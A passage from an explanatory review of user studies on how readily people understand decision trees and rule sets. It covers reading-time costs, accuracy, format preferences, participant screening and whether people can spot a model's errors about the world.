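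The researchers recruited 900 online workers and analyzed the answers of 367. The table gives the estimated extra time per question, counting only correct answers:

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Naming the concepts separately | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
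| One more repetition of the relevant terms | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence on length is slightly inconsistent, because the effect is statistically significant only for food in the text but only for medicines in the table of results. Both estimates are in the same direction, however. Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry more about length and new concepts than about repeated terms.

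When several rules mention "coughing and tired", a designer can repeat those words or shorten the rules by defining "flu-like" once and using that name instead. The researchers were surprised to find that participants were slower with the separate definitions, possibly because they had to look in two places.

This may not count against Shapiro's approach to the chess endgame, which relied on named sub-problems. His names meant something to a chess player, while the participants were meeting each concept for the first time and used it only briefly. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. Names probably help when readers already know the idea or will use it many times.

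None of the changes in the table had a clear effect on accuracy. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between trees with two and three levels. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people facing harder rules seem to have taken more time instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy fell sharply, so a busy doctor might make mistakes that a volunteer with more time would avoid.

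Questions about a changed fact were the hardest here too. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to predict the recommendation, and got more of them wrong.

### Do people prefer the shortest rule?

More than 90 percent of Piltaver's participants found a tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10. The wider evidence is less consistent. Piltaver and colleagues cite a study by Allahyari and Lavesson as showing that complexity makes models harder to understand, while Lage and colleagues cite it as showing that larger models can be easier to interpret. Both interpretations could be right if the effect of size depended on which models the students in that study were comparing.

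People may not always choose the shortest rule, because extra detail can make a statement sound more convincing even though each added condition makes it apply to fewer cases. For example, a rule that mentions fever, cough and recent travel may seem like a better account of an infection than one that mentions only fever.

Preferences can also depend on profession. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared a formula for financial decisions with three simplified forms of the same rule. With every form, participants correctly said how a given condition affected the prediction in 92 to 100 percent of answers, but they found the simplified forms easier. Finance and risk specialists chose a "directional" rule in 57 percent of assessments, while AI researchers chose point scores in 72 percent.

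People may also like a format without understanding it better. Participants in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* preferred trees to two other kinds of explanation. The researchers chose trees for their prototype, but cautioned that this preference doesn't show that trees improve understanding or clinical performance.

### Who took the tests

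Many participants were students or paid online workers, and the online studies kept only those who passed a screening. Lage and colleagues excluded 59 percent of their recruits, mostly for failing practice questions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people and kept 340. The results therefore probably overstate how well the general public can read these models.

These experiments may understate what trained people can do. In Piltaver's survey, data-mining experts found the unusual property in 89 percent of cases and students in 64 percent. However, expertise in data mining is different from expertise in medicine or credit. A doctor may know the symptoms well but never have seen a decision tree.

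The models were also small. Lage's rule sets had at most ten lines, apart from any separate definitions, and Piltaver's trees had at most 11 leaves, whereas Quinlan's chess tree had 177 nodes. We can't safely assume that reading time keeps growing by a second per line at that size, because people may give up.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

The main experiments tested these abilities:

| Study | Working out the output | Judging what would change it | Other tasks |
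|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | yes | yes | none |
| Piltaver and colleagues | yes | yes | checking statements, finding unusual cases |
| Huysmans and colleagues | yes | no | checking statements, comparing models |
| Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec | no | no | describing a class, judging whether facts are enough |
| Lage and colleagues | yes | yes | checking a suggested output |

None of these tasks measured whether people notice that a model is wrong about the world. The closest was checking a statement, but only against what the tree implies. In one of Piltaver's questions, participants had to decide whether, according to the tree, amphibians have a backbone and don't breathe. Participants who know about frogs might reject the statement immediately, but the correct answer depended on the tree.

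Researchers often exclude outside knowledge on purpose. Lage and colleagues asked about aliens so that nobody could answer from experience. Participants in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), which compared trees with rule lists and rule sets, were told to ignore any mismatch between the models and reality. Excluding outside knowledge makes it easier to measure reading alone, but it removes the knowledge people need to catch an error.

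Lage and colleagues describe a case where that knowledge mattered. A model for pneumonia patients had learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. By inspecting the model, researchers found that these patients survived more often because doctors treated them more aggressively. Someone could have worked out the model's output for every patient without realizing that using it to decide who needed treatment was dangerous.

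Asking people how much they trust a model doesn't show whether they can spot its mistakes. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants worked out which move a decision tree would make in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, then rated their trust in it. A high rating could mean that the tree plays well or that its mistakes are hard to see. A more direct test is to give people faulty models and count how many they identify. *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis* cites a study of this kind by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the faulty models relied on the wrong signals in the data. Researchers could plant a false rule in a tree or list, such as one that treats asthma as protective, and see how many doctors object.
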